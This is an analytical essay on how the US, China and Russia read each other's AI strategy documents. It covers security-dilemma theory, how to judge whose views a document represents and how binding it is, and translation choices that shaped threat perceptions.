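# How Rival Governments Read Each Other's Published AI Strategies

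## What governments publish about AI and why rivals worry about it

Governments set out their aims for artificial intelligence (AI) in public documents, and officials and scholars in rival states study those documents for signs of intent. On 23 July 2025, President Trump launched the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three days later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which calls on "all parties" to develop and govern AI together. Within a week, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) offered its members an English translation in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) and saw in the Chinese plan an "ambition to shape global AI governance". By September, Xiao Qian, of the Center for International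 Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had examined the American plan in *Behind America's New AI Policy* (2025).

### Four kinds of document

Rivals draw on four kinds of text. One is the national plan, which covers the whole field, from research and industry to schools and power supply. An early example is China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Governments continue to issue new plans. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a plan for international cooperation that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, issued with other departments in July 2026.

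In a military strategy, a defence ministry or an armed service explains how it means to build AI into its forces. National plans can also contain military proposals, so a foreign analyst interested only in weapons still has to read them. The American plan has a section on AI in the Department of Defense (since September 2025 the Department of War), and Xiao highlighted its proposals for a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, access to commercial cloud computing during a major conflict, and military colleges that also serve as centres of AI research.

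When the United States imposed export controls in October 2022 on sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, its officials gave reasons. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, collects several. The Commerce Department cited the Chinese military's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Gregory Allen, an analyst outside government, saw the controls as an attempt to "choke off China's access to the future of AI".

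The last kind is think-tank and advisory reports. They don't commit any government to anything, but there are many of them, and they often spell out what an official text leaves vague. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, reproduces the American plan with comments from the centre's researchers inserted in the text.

### Why governments publish them

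A government that wanted only to instruct its own officials could do so in private. Still, much of the American plan reads like instructions. It lists actions, many with a lead agency. For example, it assigns the Office of Management and Budget to find regulations to repeal and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to measure AI's effect on employment. It also calls for several departments to prioritize AI skills in their education and workforce funding, which an agency can cite when it argues for money in the next budget round.

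Other passages are written for voters. The White House promised "high-paying jobs for American workers" and attacked "radical climate dogma", a dispute with domestic opponents that has little to do with China. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) then collected praise from trade associations and other groups. One of them, a lobby for small technology companies, commended the President for acting to "counter China's growing influence", so language about a foreign rival evidently appeals to some domestic groups too.

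Allies also read these plans, and they are not always reassured. The United States Studies Centre's *America's AI Action Plan*, an Australian commentary, noted that partners who buy American AI must expect tighter export controls and security requirements in return. The British institute Chatham House gave its verdict in the title of *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025). Some passages are warnings to rivals, such as the American plan's section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The Chinese plan has a different mix of audiences. It assigns no tasks to named Chinese ministries, and it tries to win over foreign governments, above all those of developing countries.

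All these audiences receive the same text, so a foreign analyst who takes each sentence as a message to his own government will read too much into some of them, particularly those that the publishing government could write without risking or giving up anything. But a line written for voters may also be sincere, and an official may later have to act on it.

The American plan also directs the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI for national security, and to adapt American programmes to the results. If Chinese planners do the same, each country will set the pace of its own build-up partly by its estimate of the other's.

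### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the danger in this arrangement the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack and gathers power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to fear them. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defined the dilemma as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

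Jervis's naval example shows that the process can happen with little malice. Britain required a fleet large enough to protect its shipping, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany began building a large navy before the First World War, the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, objected that German superiority at sea would expose Britain to invasion, while no British naval victory could bring British forces nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged that the British were right to see the German navy as an instrument against them, but that they overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the British navy.

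People inside a government find it hard to see why its plans worry rivals. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the US Senate that only a nation with aggressive plans had cause to fear the NATO treaty, and quoted the proverb that the guilty flee when no man pursueth. Jervis explained the reasoning: if the other side knows that we are harmless, its objections prove that it is not. An official who regards an AI strategy as plainly defensive can likewise treat a rival's complaint about it as proof that the rival is a threat.

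Jervis also explained the dilemma with a game, the Stag Hunt. Two governments each choose between restraint and arming. Both like mutual restraint best. Arming alone comes second, mutual arming third, and restraint while the other arms is worst. Call the values of these four outcomes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, in that order, and let *p* be the probability that the other side will hold back. Restraint is then worth *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d* and arming *pb* + (1 − *p*)*c*, so restraint pays only when

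$$p > \frac{c-d}{(a-b)+(c-d)}$$

With values of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, with *d* = −7 for example, the threshold rises to nine tenths. A government that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to show restraint will then arm, even though mutual restraint is still its first choice. Jervis held that this fear of exploitation drives the dilemma more than anything else. He cited the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country could tolerate losing a lead for a while, while its advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

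Published strategies can affect both parts of this calculation. Cooperative wording raises *p* if the reader believes it. The American plan claims that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits." This affects *d* because a Chinese reader who accepts the claim has reason to think that China would lose a lot by coming second.

Dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military purposes, worsens the problem. A battleship is recognisable as a warship, but the same advanced chips can train a commercial chatbot or help to design a missile. Kot argues that the harder it is for outsiders to tell the uses apart, the more fear and competition follow. Restraint also becomes harder to demonstrate, since a country that wanted to look harmless might have to give up the civilian benefits too. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point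 in an Era of Distrust*, applied Herz's idea to AI and added that the technology's opacity and speed of change make intentions difficult to verify. She took the American phrase "winning the AI race" as a sign that AI had become central to geopolitical rivalry.

### Two models of how conflict starts

The security dilemma describes states that want only security. The right advice for dealing with a rival is completely different if the rival wants more than that. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, compared two models. In the spiral model, which he linked to the First World War, two governments exaggerate each other's hostility although they could resolve their differences, and each confirms the other's fears by relying on threats. In the deterrence model, which he linked to the Second World War, an expansionist state underestimates other states' willingness to fight, and their offers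 of compromise embolden it.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* breaks each model into steps. In the spiral model, firmness is dangerous because the target is seeking security. One government punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The target, frightened or angry, widens its aims or grows readier to use force, so the first government concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, restraint is dangerous because the other state is expansionist. That state thinks its threats produced a concession, so it makes more demands. When the other side finally stands firm, the expansionist state does not believe the warning.

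Jervis thought adherents of the two models disagreed mostly about what particular states want. Two analysts can therefore share every theoretical premise, read the same Chinese AI plan, and recommend opposite policies because one thinks China is a security seeker and the other does not. Mounting hostility does not settle what a state wants either. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly strong threats and measures through the 1930s, up to the oil embargo and Pearl Harbor. But Jervis argued that these moves largely revealed an existing conflict, because Japan would risk defeat to keep its dominance of China and the United States would fight to prevent it.

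The line between security seekers and expansionists is rough, because some governments expand in the belief that nothing else will make them safe. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, called the hardest version a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but no available arrangement can make both feel safe. Better understanding would not help much in that case. In Security in Context's *How to Disrupt Feedback Loops of War in Beijing and Washington*, Van Jackson, a former Pentagon strategist, doubted that either China or the United States has purely defensive aims today. If Jackson is right, some hostile readings of AI documents are correct.

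### False alarms and missed threats

A reader can thus raise a false alarm, by seeing a threat where none exists, or miss a real threat. With the same evidence, guarding against one error makes the other more likely. An analyst who reports hostility on slight grounds will miss few threats but raise many false alarms, while one who holds out for proof will do the reverse.

In the Stag Hunt, a government holds back only if the chance that its rival will do the same is above some threshold. A higher threshold means more needless arming but less misplaced trust. Suppose each rival is 80 per cent likely to hold back. A government with a threshold of 90 per cent arms against all of them, though four times in five the rival would have held back. A government with a threshold of 50 per cent trusts them all and is caught out one time in five. Neither has reasoned badly, since they differ in how large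 a loss they could withstand.

Interwar Europe offers examples of both false alarms and missed threats. France demanded a great deal of security after 1918, kept a large army and moved quickly against German assertiveness, which Jervis suggests may have caused needless hostility during the 1920s. British leaders had concluded from the First World War that fear breeds war, so they tended to see Hitler's grievances as limited and legitimate, and followed a policy that would have suited a Germany content with the existing order. Their knowledge of the security dilemma, which should protect against false alarms, helped them miss a real threat.

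When a rival's intentions are unclear, both assuming the worst and waiting for certainty carry risks. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, once argued for building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt, because the weapons would be needed if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was peaceful. His argument left out how the weapons might affect a peaceful Soviet Union. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, held that many sources of intelligence error are dilemmas with no cure, and counted worst-case analysis among the remedies that are either impractical or create new problems as they solve old ones. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, used Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to show that planners who count on a clear signal before they act can be caught by surprise.

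Jervis advised designing policies that do not fail disastrously if the estimate behind them is wrong, with enough firmness to deter an expansionist state and enough reassurance to calm one that seeks security. He conceded that neither policymakers nor academics had worked out how to do this. A more modest hope is to improve the evidence used to tell the two kinds of state apart. With the same evidence, reducing the risk of mistaking one for the other raises the risk of the opposite mistake. A reader who knows who wrote a document, what its terms mean in the original language and whether funding followed can reduce both risks.

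### What outsiders can observe

The public evidence of how governments read each other's AI strategies is mostly American and Chinese, with some from Russia. It consists largely of what scholars, think tanks and officials have chosen to publish. Governments normally keep their intelligence assessments of a rival's AI programme secret, so little is known publicly about what they conclude from each other's documents, or how much they rely on those documents compared with intercepted messages or satellite images.

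Historians of earlier rivalries could at least wait for the archives, but Jervis warned that even complete Cold War records might not show how either side would have answered a friendlier policy. He found elements of a security dilemma in that conflict but traced its root to a clash of social systems. Jervis also recalled a historian's remark that Disraeli's cabinet, which greatly exaggerated Russian ambitions, would have been reassured by reading the czar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the czar had known that the British could read the telegrams, he could have used them to deceive, and the cabinet would have had no reason to believe them. Every published AI strategy has the same problem, because the government publishing it knows that its rivals will read it.

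## Establishing who a document speaks for

The czar's telegrams at least came from the czar. Much of what rivals quote as another government's policy comes from people who cannot commit that government to anything, such as a professor, a junior officer or an advisory panel. Before asking whether a text is honest, a reader has to find out whose text it is. Four questions settle most of this:

1. *Who issued and approved it?* The publisher's name is not enough, because official publishers also print private opinions.
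2. *Whom does it bind?* Some texts order named offices to act. Others describe what their authors would like to happen.
3. *Whom does it address?* A president talks differently to budget officials, foreign governments and schoolchildren.
4. *Does later policy cite or fund it?* The answer can take years to appear, and it can raise or lower the weight that a text deserved on the day it came out.

The two plans of July 2025 differ in almost every respect. *America's AI Action Plan* came out of an executive order from President Trump's first days in office. According to *China's New AI Plan*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy and technology, the White House science office, the President's AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser jointly led the work. ChinaTalk still describes the plan as a list of recommendations that other agencies will haggle over. But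 on the day of its release, Trump signed executive orders on data-centre permits, AI exports and political neutrality in the models the government buys, which turned those parts of the plan into instructions.

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan is harder to attribute. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* credits it to the World AI Conference in Shanghai rather than to the government directly, but the Foreign Ministry published the text, so it is fair to treat it as the government's position. Just Security reads it mainly as a sign of the general direction of policy. The plan is an appeal to foreign governments, while the American plan is a domestic work programme, so comparing them is a poor basis for concluding that China wants cooperation and the United States wants dominance. The State Council's "AI Plus" opinions, issued a month later, are a closer counterpart to the American plan.

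### Ranking Chinese and American texts

The table orders the main types of text by how far each commits its government.

| Rank | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State Council plan: directs ministries and provinces | Statute: binds the executive branch and can supply money |
| 2 | Ministry plan: directs one ministry's offices and guides the industries it supervises | Executive order: directs federal agencies within existing law |
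| 3 | White paper: states an official position, usually without assigning work | Strategy: sets priorities that agencies still have to turn into orders and budgets |
| 4 | Military textbook: shows what officers study, which may differ from what the forces adopt | Department memorandum: orders action inside one department |
| 5 | Newspaper commentary: ranges from semi-official argument to personal opinion | Commission report: advises Congress or the President |
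| 6 | Scholar's article: gives the author's view | Think-tank report: gives the authors' view, sometimes at an agency's request |

The rows don't match exactly across the two countries. China has statutes too, and a document from the Communist Party's Central Committee outranks anything the State Council issues alone. An American statute can authorise a programme without funding it, and then little happens until Congress passes a separate appropriation. A president can issue an executive order quickly, but a successor can revoke it just as quickly, as Trump did with President Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. A department memorandum may bind its recipients more tightly than a national strategy binds anyone, but it applies to far fewer people.

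A document's label can mislead readers about its authority. The State Council Information Office issues white papers that set out the Chinese government's position. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, also issues "white papers" on AI, but these carry much less authority. Newspaper commentary varies just as widely. In *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, foreign affairs commentaries under the byline Zhong Sheng have official backing and deserve more weight than a professor's column in the same issue. The State Council's major documents are easier to recognise because their serial numbers begin with *Guofa*, roughly "issued by the State Council".

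An American commission on the management of space security confused publisher with author in January 2001. The commission, which Donald Rumsfeld chaired until his nomination as defense secretary, warned of a "space Pearl Harbor". As a warning sign, it quoted a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, on how tempting an attack on American space systems would be for a weaker country. In *Lost in Translation*, Kulacki (2006) traced the quotation to an opinion essay by a junior officer, Wang Hucheng, in a Xinhua magazine. Xinhua carries official statements, but it also owns hundreds of publications. Most of the essay had nothing to do with space, and Wang had taken his list of American weaknesses from American sources, including a plan by the US Space Command, so the commission was presenting American worries to Congress as Chinese intentions.

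Kulacki gives a second example, the 1999 Chinese book *Unrestricted Warfare*, which many Americans took for a military manual on fighting dirty against the West. Its authors were political officers whose main job was writing reportage about military life, and critics attacked the book at internal meetings of the Chinese military.

### What the targets in "AI Plus" do

The "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 belong in the top row because, despite their name, they are a directive. The State Council issued them without crediting any ministry and told the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate the work. They set targets of 70 per cent adoption of AI-powered devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. ChinaTalk points out that no objective metric exists for judging whether China has met them.

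Suppose 700 of a city's 1,000 firms have bought a chatbot subscription that their staff rarely use. The city can report 70 per cent adoption. If it counted only firms that had reorganised some of their work around AI, the figure might be 5 per cent. A foreign analyst who enters "90 per cent by 2030" in an estimate of Chinese power is therefore using a number without a settled meaning.

The targets still have an effect because officials study the wording to work out what Beijing will reward as the text circulates to lower and lower levels of government. Ministries, provinces and technologically strong cities then draw up their own programmes to show commitment, so even a vague percentage can lead to substantial spending. ChinaTalk also reads the passages on consumer products as a signal to entrepreneurs that a crackdown is unlikely in the near future.

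ChinaTalk notes that Chinese political campaigns have produced as many disasters as successes, and that the American plan is more detailed about which bureaucratic procedures to use. So the best evidence of what "AI Plus" achieves will come from provincial programmes, procurement notices and local budgets.

A high-ranking document's omissions are weaker evidence than its orders. "AI Plus" does not mention defence and mentions national security only once, compared with 24 times in the American plan. This does not show that Beijing sees no military use for AI, because "AI Plus" is an economic directive from the State Council, where military plans would not belong. ChinaTalk considers it almost certain that the Chinese military has plans of its own.

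Lower-ranking texts can help explain a higher-ranking one. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar who helped draft the document, said in an interview that the drafters agreed that "a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk". The interview isn't binding, but it helps explain why such a long document has only one item on AI safety, near the end.

### How weak sources gained authority

In 2003 the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on Chinese military power cited a Hong Kong newspaper's claim that China had developed and tested a "parasitic microsatellite", a small device that could attach itself to another country's satellite and disable it on command. The 2004 edition cited the same article and added that tests in space would follow soon.

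Kulacki and Wright (2004), in *A Military Intelligence Failure?*, traced the claim backwards. The newspaper was apparently *Sing Tao*, and an American government monitoring service had translated its January 2001 article. They found more than 70 versions of the story on Chinese websites. The earliest dated from October 2000 and came from Hong Chaofei, a self-described "military enthusiast" in a small town in Anhui province. Hong's website also described a "scaring bow", a cheap gadget that would make fighter aircraft react as if an enemy had locked on to them. The other versions used Hong's descriptions, often word for word.

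The claim about China's "parasite satellite" weapon looked more credible each time it was passed on. *Sing Tao*'s editors tidied the prose, the monitoring service gave American analysts an English text, and the Pentagon passed the claim to Congress. The Pentagon warned that it could not confirm the story, but the space section of its 2004 report cited no other source. Hong then told Chinese readers that the American reaction showed China was almost ready to deploy the weapon. Kulacki and Wright searched a database of more than ten million Chinese articles for the term "parasite satellite" and found it once, in a speculative sentence about the distant future.

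Kulacki and Wright took no position on whether China was developing such a weapon. That was wise, because in January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. A threat can be real even when a source reporting it is worthless, and better sources existed. Kulacki found 50 articles in the same database that mentioned both lasers and anti-satellite weapons, all from a one-year period for which the Pentagon had relied on press articles about Chinese anti-satellite lasers. In one of them, a technician's comparisons suggested that China had already tested beam-steering technology similar to an American laser's. An analyst who checked where claims came from could have dismissed a false alarm and still noticed a real programme.

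The "Gerasimov doctrine" had a far more senior source, General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, who published an article in the *Military-Industrial Courier*, a Russian defence weekly, in February 2013. romeosquared.eu (2018) traces the article to a speech at a military academy. According to the Internet Governance Project, Gerasimov was describing methods he thought the United States had used in Libya and the Arab Spring, and asking scholars to help Russia understand them in case it became a target.

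Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, discussed the article on his blog and called its ideas the "Gerasimov doctrine". He never meant that Gerasimov literally had a doctrine, according to Riddle's *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*. But in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, Western journalists and some specialists came to believe that the article was a blueprint for Ukraine and for war with the West.

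Checking who had approved the article would have raised doubts about the label. Russia has an official Military Doctrine, which the president signs, and the version then in force dated from 2010. Russia's use of disguised troops and disinformation in Crimea does not show that the article guided anyone, even if Russian generals can describe their own methods under cover of describing American ones. That conduct is better evidence of how Russia operates than an article from the year before.

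Galeotti withdrew the term in *Foreign Policy* in March 2018. By then it had "acquired a destructive life of its own", a phrase quoted in MediaWell's *Russia's disinformation doctrine, rewritten by Artificial Intelligence*. The name may be part of the reason. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018) compares it to the title of an airport thriller, which suggests a concrete plan and a disciplined state to carry it out, when today's Russia is closer to a mess of feuding individuals. According to MediaWell, Gerasimov's unexpected fame abroad may also have encouraged him to expand on his views in public.

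Even a president's words can commit a government to little. On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". People who quote this line usually leave out other remarks that GantNews reported. He also said that AI brought huge opportunities and threats that were hard to foresee, that it would be better if no one gained a monopoly, and that if Russia took the lead, it would share the technology as it shares its nuclear technology.

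The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) covers a televised "open lesson" for the first day of the school year, with an expected audience of more than a million pupils. In his opening remarks, Putin congratulated parents, warned of fierce international competition and advised the pupils to choose a profession early, but said nothing about AI. The event bound no ministry and came with no budget.

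Foreign readers read much more into Putin's remark. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, corrected "more excitable outlets" that had reported a Russian plan to take over the world with AI. Elon Musk responded that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and an opinion article for CNN (2017) largely agreed. *Russia's sudden change of heart on AI*, a contributor piece in The Hill, later said that Putin had launched a major Russian effort with those words, "most notably for military use". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) puts the quotation beside speculation that someone like Putin might deliberately build power-seeking AI. Even CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), which argues against the idea of an AI arms race, opens with the shortened version. Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future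 of war* described the reassuring sentences as "lost in the din".

Those sentences don't prove good intentions, because Putin gave up nothing by promising to share a technology in which Russia did not lead. But they do mean the remark can't be treated as an announcement that Russia intends to rule the world. The national AI strategy is a better source on Russian policy. Putin approved it in October 2019 by a decree that included instructions for the government.

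### Advice that readers took for policy

American think tanks work so closely with the government that foreigners can easily mistake one for the other. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published *Extending Russia*, by James Dobbins and colleagues. The US Army sponsored the study, which examined ways to strain Russia's economy, armed forces and political standing. The researchers rated each option by its likely success, benefits, costs and risks. The options included tougher sanctions, higher American energy production, more weapons for Ukraine and encouraging regime change in Belarus.

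After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian commentators cited the RAND study as the American blueprint for the war. RAND added a notice to its website complaining that Russian entities and sympathisers had mischaracterised the research.

The study gives little support to the theory that it was a blueprint for American policy. Dobbins and colleagues warned that Washington would have to calibrate any increase in arms for Ukraine carefully, because Russia was much closer and would have the advantage in a wider war. The United States had also approved anti-tank missiles for Ukraine more than a year before the study appeared, so on this point the researchers were assessing an existing policy. Still, a Russian analyst had reason to read the study closely, because the Army paid for it and some of its options resembled things that Washington later did. The Army's sponsorship shows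 that somebody there wanted the analysis, but to show that anyone adopted it, the analyst would need an order, a budget line or at least an official strategy that took up its proposals.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is closer to power, but it cannot give orders to the executive branch. The commission describes itself, on the website of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), as a legislative-branch body that Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China and make recommendations. MeriTalk counted 32 recommendations in the commission's 2024 report, and Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) counted 30 in the latest one.

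The commission's top recommendation in 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every mental task. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies. Commissioner Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea, explained his reasoning in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He had told colleagues to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. He said the practical details were for the executive branch.

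The commission's proposal for an American AGI programme began as a precaution. Its general argument, in USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), was that whichever country gained the lead in key technologies would tip the balance of power, which would apply whether or not China had an AGI programme. Commissioner Jacob Helberg went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But the commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, mentions AGI only in connection with the American programme it recommends, and presents no evidence of a Chinese one. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke later wrote in The Wire China that they saw no sign of a major Chinese investment of that kind.

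American and British readers treated the recommendation mainly as evidence about the United States. A month after it appeared, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, took it as a sign that the case for racing was gaining influence, but judged that it had not yet changed military or industrial policy much. Nearly two years later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still cited it to show that a race narrative had taken hold in America.

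Chinese readers seem to have a fair idea of the commission's rank. The news site Guancha (观察者网), in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), called it a hawkish body under Congress. It quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, who said that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral fact-finder. Beijing's view is accurate, since the commission's legal mandate includes making recommendations, but it has drawbacks for both countries. Simon explained that Beijing sees risk and little benefit in letting technology executives talk frankly to the commissioners. When Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the first in seven years, it failed to get many of the meetings it wanted. With fewer people to question, the commissioners have to rely more on documents.

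The AGI proposal should not be quickly dismissed as harmless advice either. In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI, and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The programme's stated purpose differs from the commission's, and the comparison was common enough that the White House could have made it without borrowing from the commission. Still, a Chinese analyst would have had good reason to look at the proposal again.

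### Advice that became policy

Some unofficial texts turn out to be early drafts of official ones. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as chair and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Its final report of March 2021 was not binding and had the same formal status as the USCC's call for an AGI programme.

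The commission's recommendations did much better. It urged large public spending on American chip factories, and in 2022 Congress provided about $52 billion for the domestic chip industry. It wanted a national research resource to give academics access to computing power. Congress had already set up a task force to plan one, a pilot opened in 2024, and the 2025 plan builds on it. The commission also advised the United States to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The Pentagon promised in its 2022 review of nuclear policy to keep a human "in the loop", and in November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

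A Chinese analyst who dismissed the report as mere advice would have missed an early sign of later export controls. The commission had called for joint controls with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking equipment. The United States imposed its own broad controls 19 months later, and the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened theirs in 2023.

But an analyst who treated the whole report as policy would have been wrong too. The commission also proposed a digital service academy to train civil servants and a White House technology council under the vice president, and the government created neither.

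Readers in 2021 had some clues to the report's prospects. The commission had drafted legislative language for Congress to use, whereas the USCC later left the details of its AGI programme to others. The commission's leaders also had inside knowledge of the Pentagon and the industry, and Congress had already put some of its earlier recommendations into law.

It is harder to say how much of this the commission caused. Members of Congress had introduced a bill for chip subsidies in 2020, and many companies were lobbying for the money, so the commission may partly have written down a view that was already forming in Washington. The report would have been no less useful to a rival trying to forecast American policy.

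## Translating terms that mean different things to each side

A Chinese analyst who reads English can read an American commission's report in the original, but few officials in Washington can read a State Council plan in Chinese, so they depend on a translator. Translators often have to choose one meaning where the original allows several, and their readers may never learn that they made a choice.

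### The goal for 2030

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan calls for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Word for word, this is "world", "main or major", "artificial intelligence", "innovation centre". Chinese has no articles, and the noun here could be singular or plural, so the phrase can mean either "a major AI innovation centre" or "the main AI innovation centre", but an English translator has to pick one.

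English versions of China's 2017 AI plan differ in how strongly they state its goal. The Chinese government's website used the mildest wording, "a global innovation center", in *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), published the day the plan came out. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs (FLIA) chose "the major" center of the world in *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The most widely used English text, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), has "the world's primary AI innovation center". It comes from DigiChina, a translation project that began at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University. Others preferred "premier", including CNAS in *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) and the Council on Foreign Relations in *Beijing's AI Strategy*. Xinhua, the Chinese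 state news agency, still had no fixed version seven years later, and used both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center" in *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024).

Suppose that in 2030 American laboratories have the best models and Chinese ones come a close second. China would then have met a goal of becoming "a major" centre but missed a goal of becoming "the primary" one, which requires overtaking the United States. "Premier" also implies first place, and suggests prestige.

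The plan itself contains evidence for both readings. In the Chinese text, 主要 also describes 世界主要发达国家, "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. But in the goals for 2025, AI is to become the 主要动力 of industrial upgrading, which both FLIA and DigiChina translate as "the main driving force". The drafters did not add 之一, "one of", which would have ruled out the stronger reading, or write 首要, "foremost", which would have ruled out the weaker one.

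"A major" is probably the safer translation, since it doesn't claim more than the Chinese does and the government's own English supports it, although a government has reasons to sound modest to foreigners. The choice matters less than it first appears to, because the plan is ambitious with either adjective. The same sentence calls for "world-leading" theories, technologies and applications, and the text just below it calls for China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

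Paraphrase distorted China's goal more than translation did. Global Trade Alert's *State Council released plan to nurture artificial intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) rendered it as becoming the "unquestioned world leader". *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites DigiChina's work but describes China as aiming to be the "primary" leader in the technology, whereas DigiChina referred only to an innovation centre. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) quotes the goal correctly and warns against exaggerating Chinese progress, but it includes a table that describes the plan as a roadmap to "dominate" the sector. Dominating means having power over others, which the Chinese phrase does not mention.

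The stronger wording appeared alongside stronger conclusions. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* quoted the goal as "premier" and suggested that the United States was fretting while the Trump administration tried to cut science spending. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, who would soon chair the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, predicted that the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030, a remark quoted in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025). The rest of the plan gave both Axios and Schmidt reason to worry even without a mistranslation. A reader who took the goal to be "a major" centre could still have favoured more research funding, but would have had less reason to talk of war.

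### Safety or security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". One of the 2017 plan's goals for 2025 is the ability to carry out 安全 assessments of AI. FLIA translated this as "safety assessment" and DigiChina as "security assessment".

The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety", "security" or both at once, and the English word a translator chooses affects how American officials read a policy. A diplomat who reads "safety assessment" will think of tests for accidents and dangerous behaviour, which American laboratories also run, and may see a subject for talks. A trade official who reads "security assessment" may think of protecting the state and suspect censorship or a barrier to foreign products. Since 2023, Chinese regulators have required an 安全 assessment for chatbots that could influence public opinion. Neither English word fully describes it, because its technical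 standard covers politically forbidden content as well as discrimination.

Chinese translations can hide the English distinction between "safety" and "security". In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to show that the institute would focus on crime and threats to the nation. The usual Chinese translation of both names is 人工智能安全研究所, so readers miss the change unless the translator adds a note.

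Context sometimes shows whether 安全 means "safety" or "security". For example, 国家安全 is always "national security". Otherwise, the best guide is who carries out the assessment and what they test for. DigiChina's translators evidently chose case by case, because they also wrote of AI's "potential safety risks".

### Military-civil fusion

China calls its policy of linking its civilian and military industry 军民融合. American officials call it "military-civil fusion", while DigiChina translated the term as "civil-military integration" and FLIA as "military and civilian integration".

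"Fusion" is a fair translation of 融合, which means blending or merging, but Chinese planners use the word broadly. In the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, it describes the spread of AI through ordinary industries, which English translators would normally call "integration". If translators use "fusion" only for the military policy, "military-civil fusion", that policy sounds more complete than other kinds of 融合.

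The verbs used with the term also matter. The 2017 plan tells officials to "promote" the exchange of military and civilian research and to "form" a new pattern of integration. This wording suggests that the pattern did not yet exist, since governments don't usually order officials to form something that already does.

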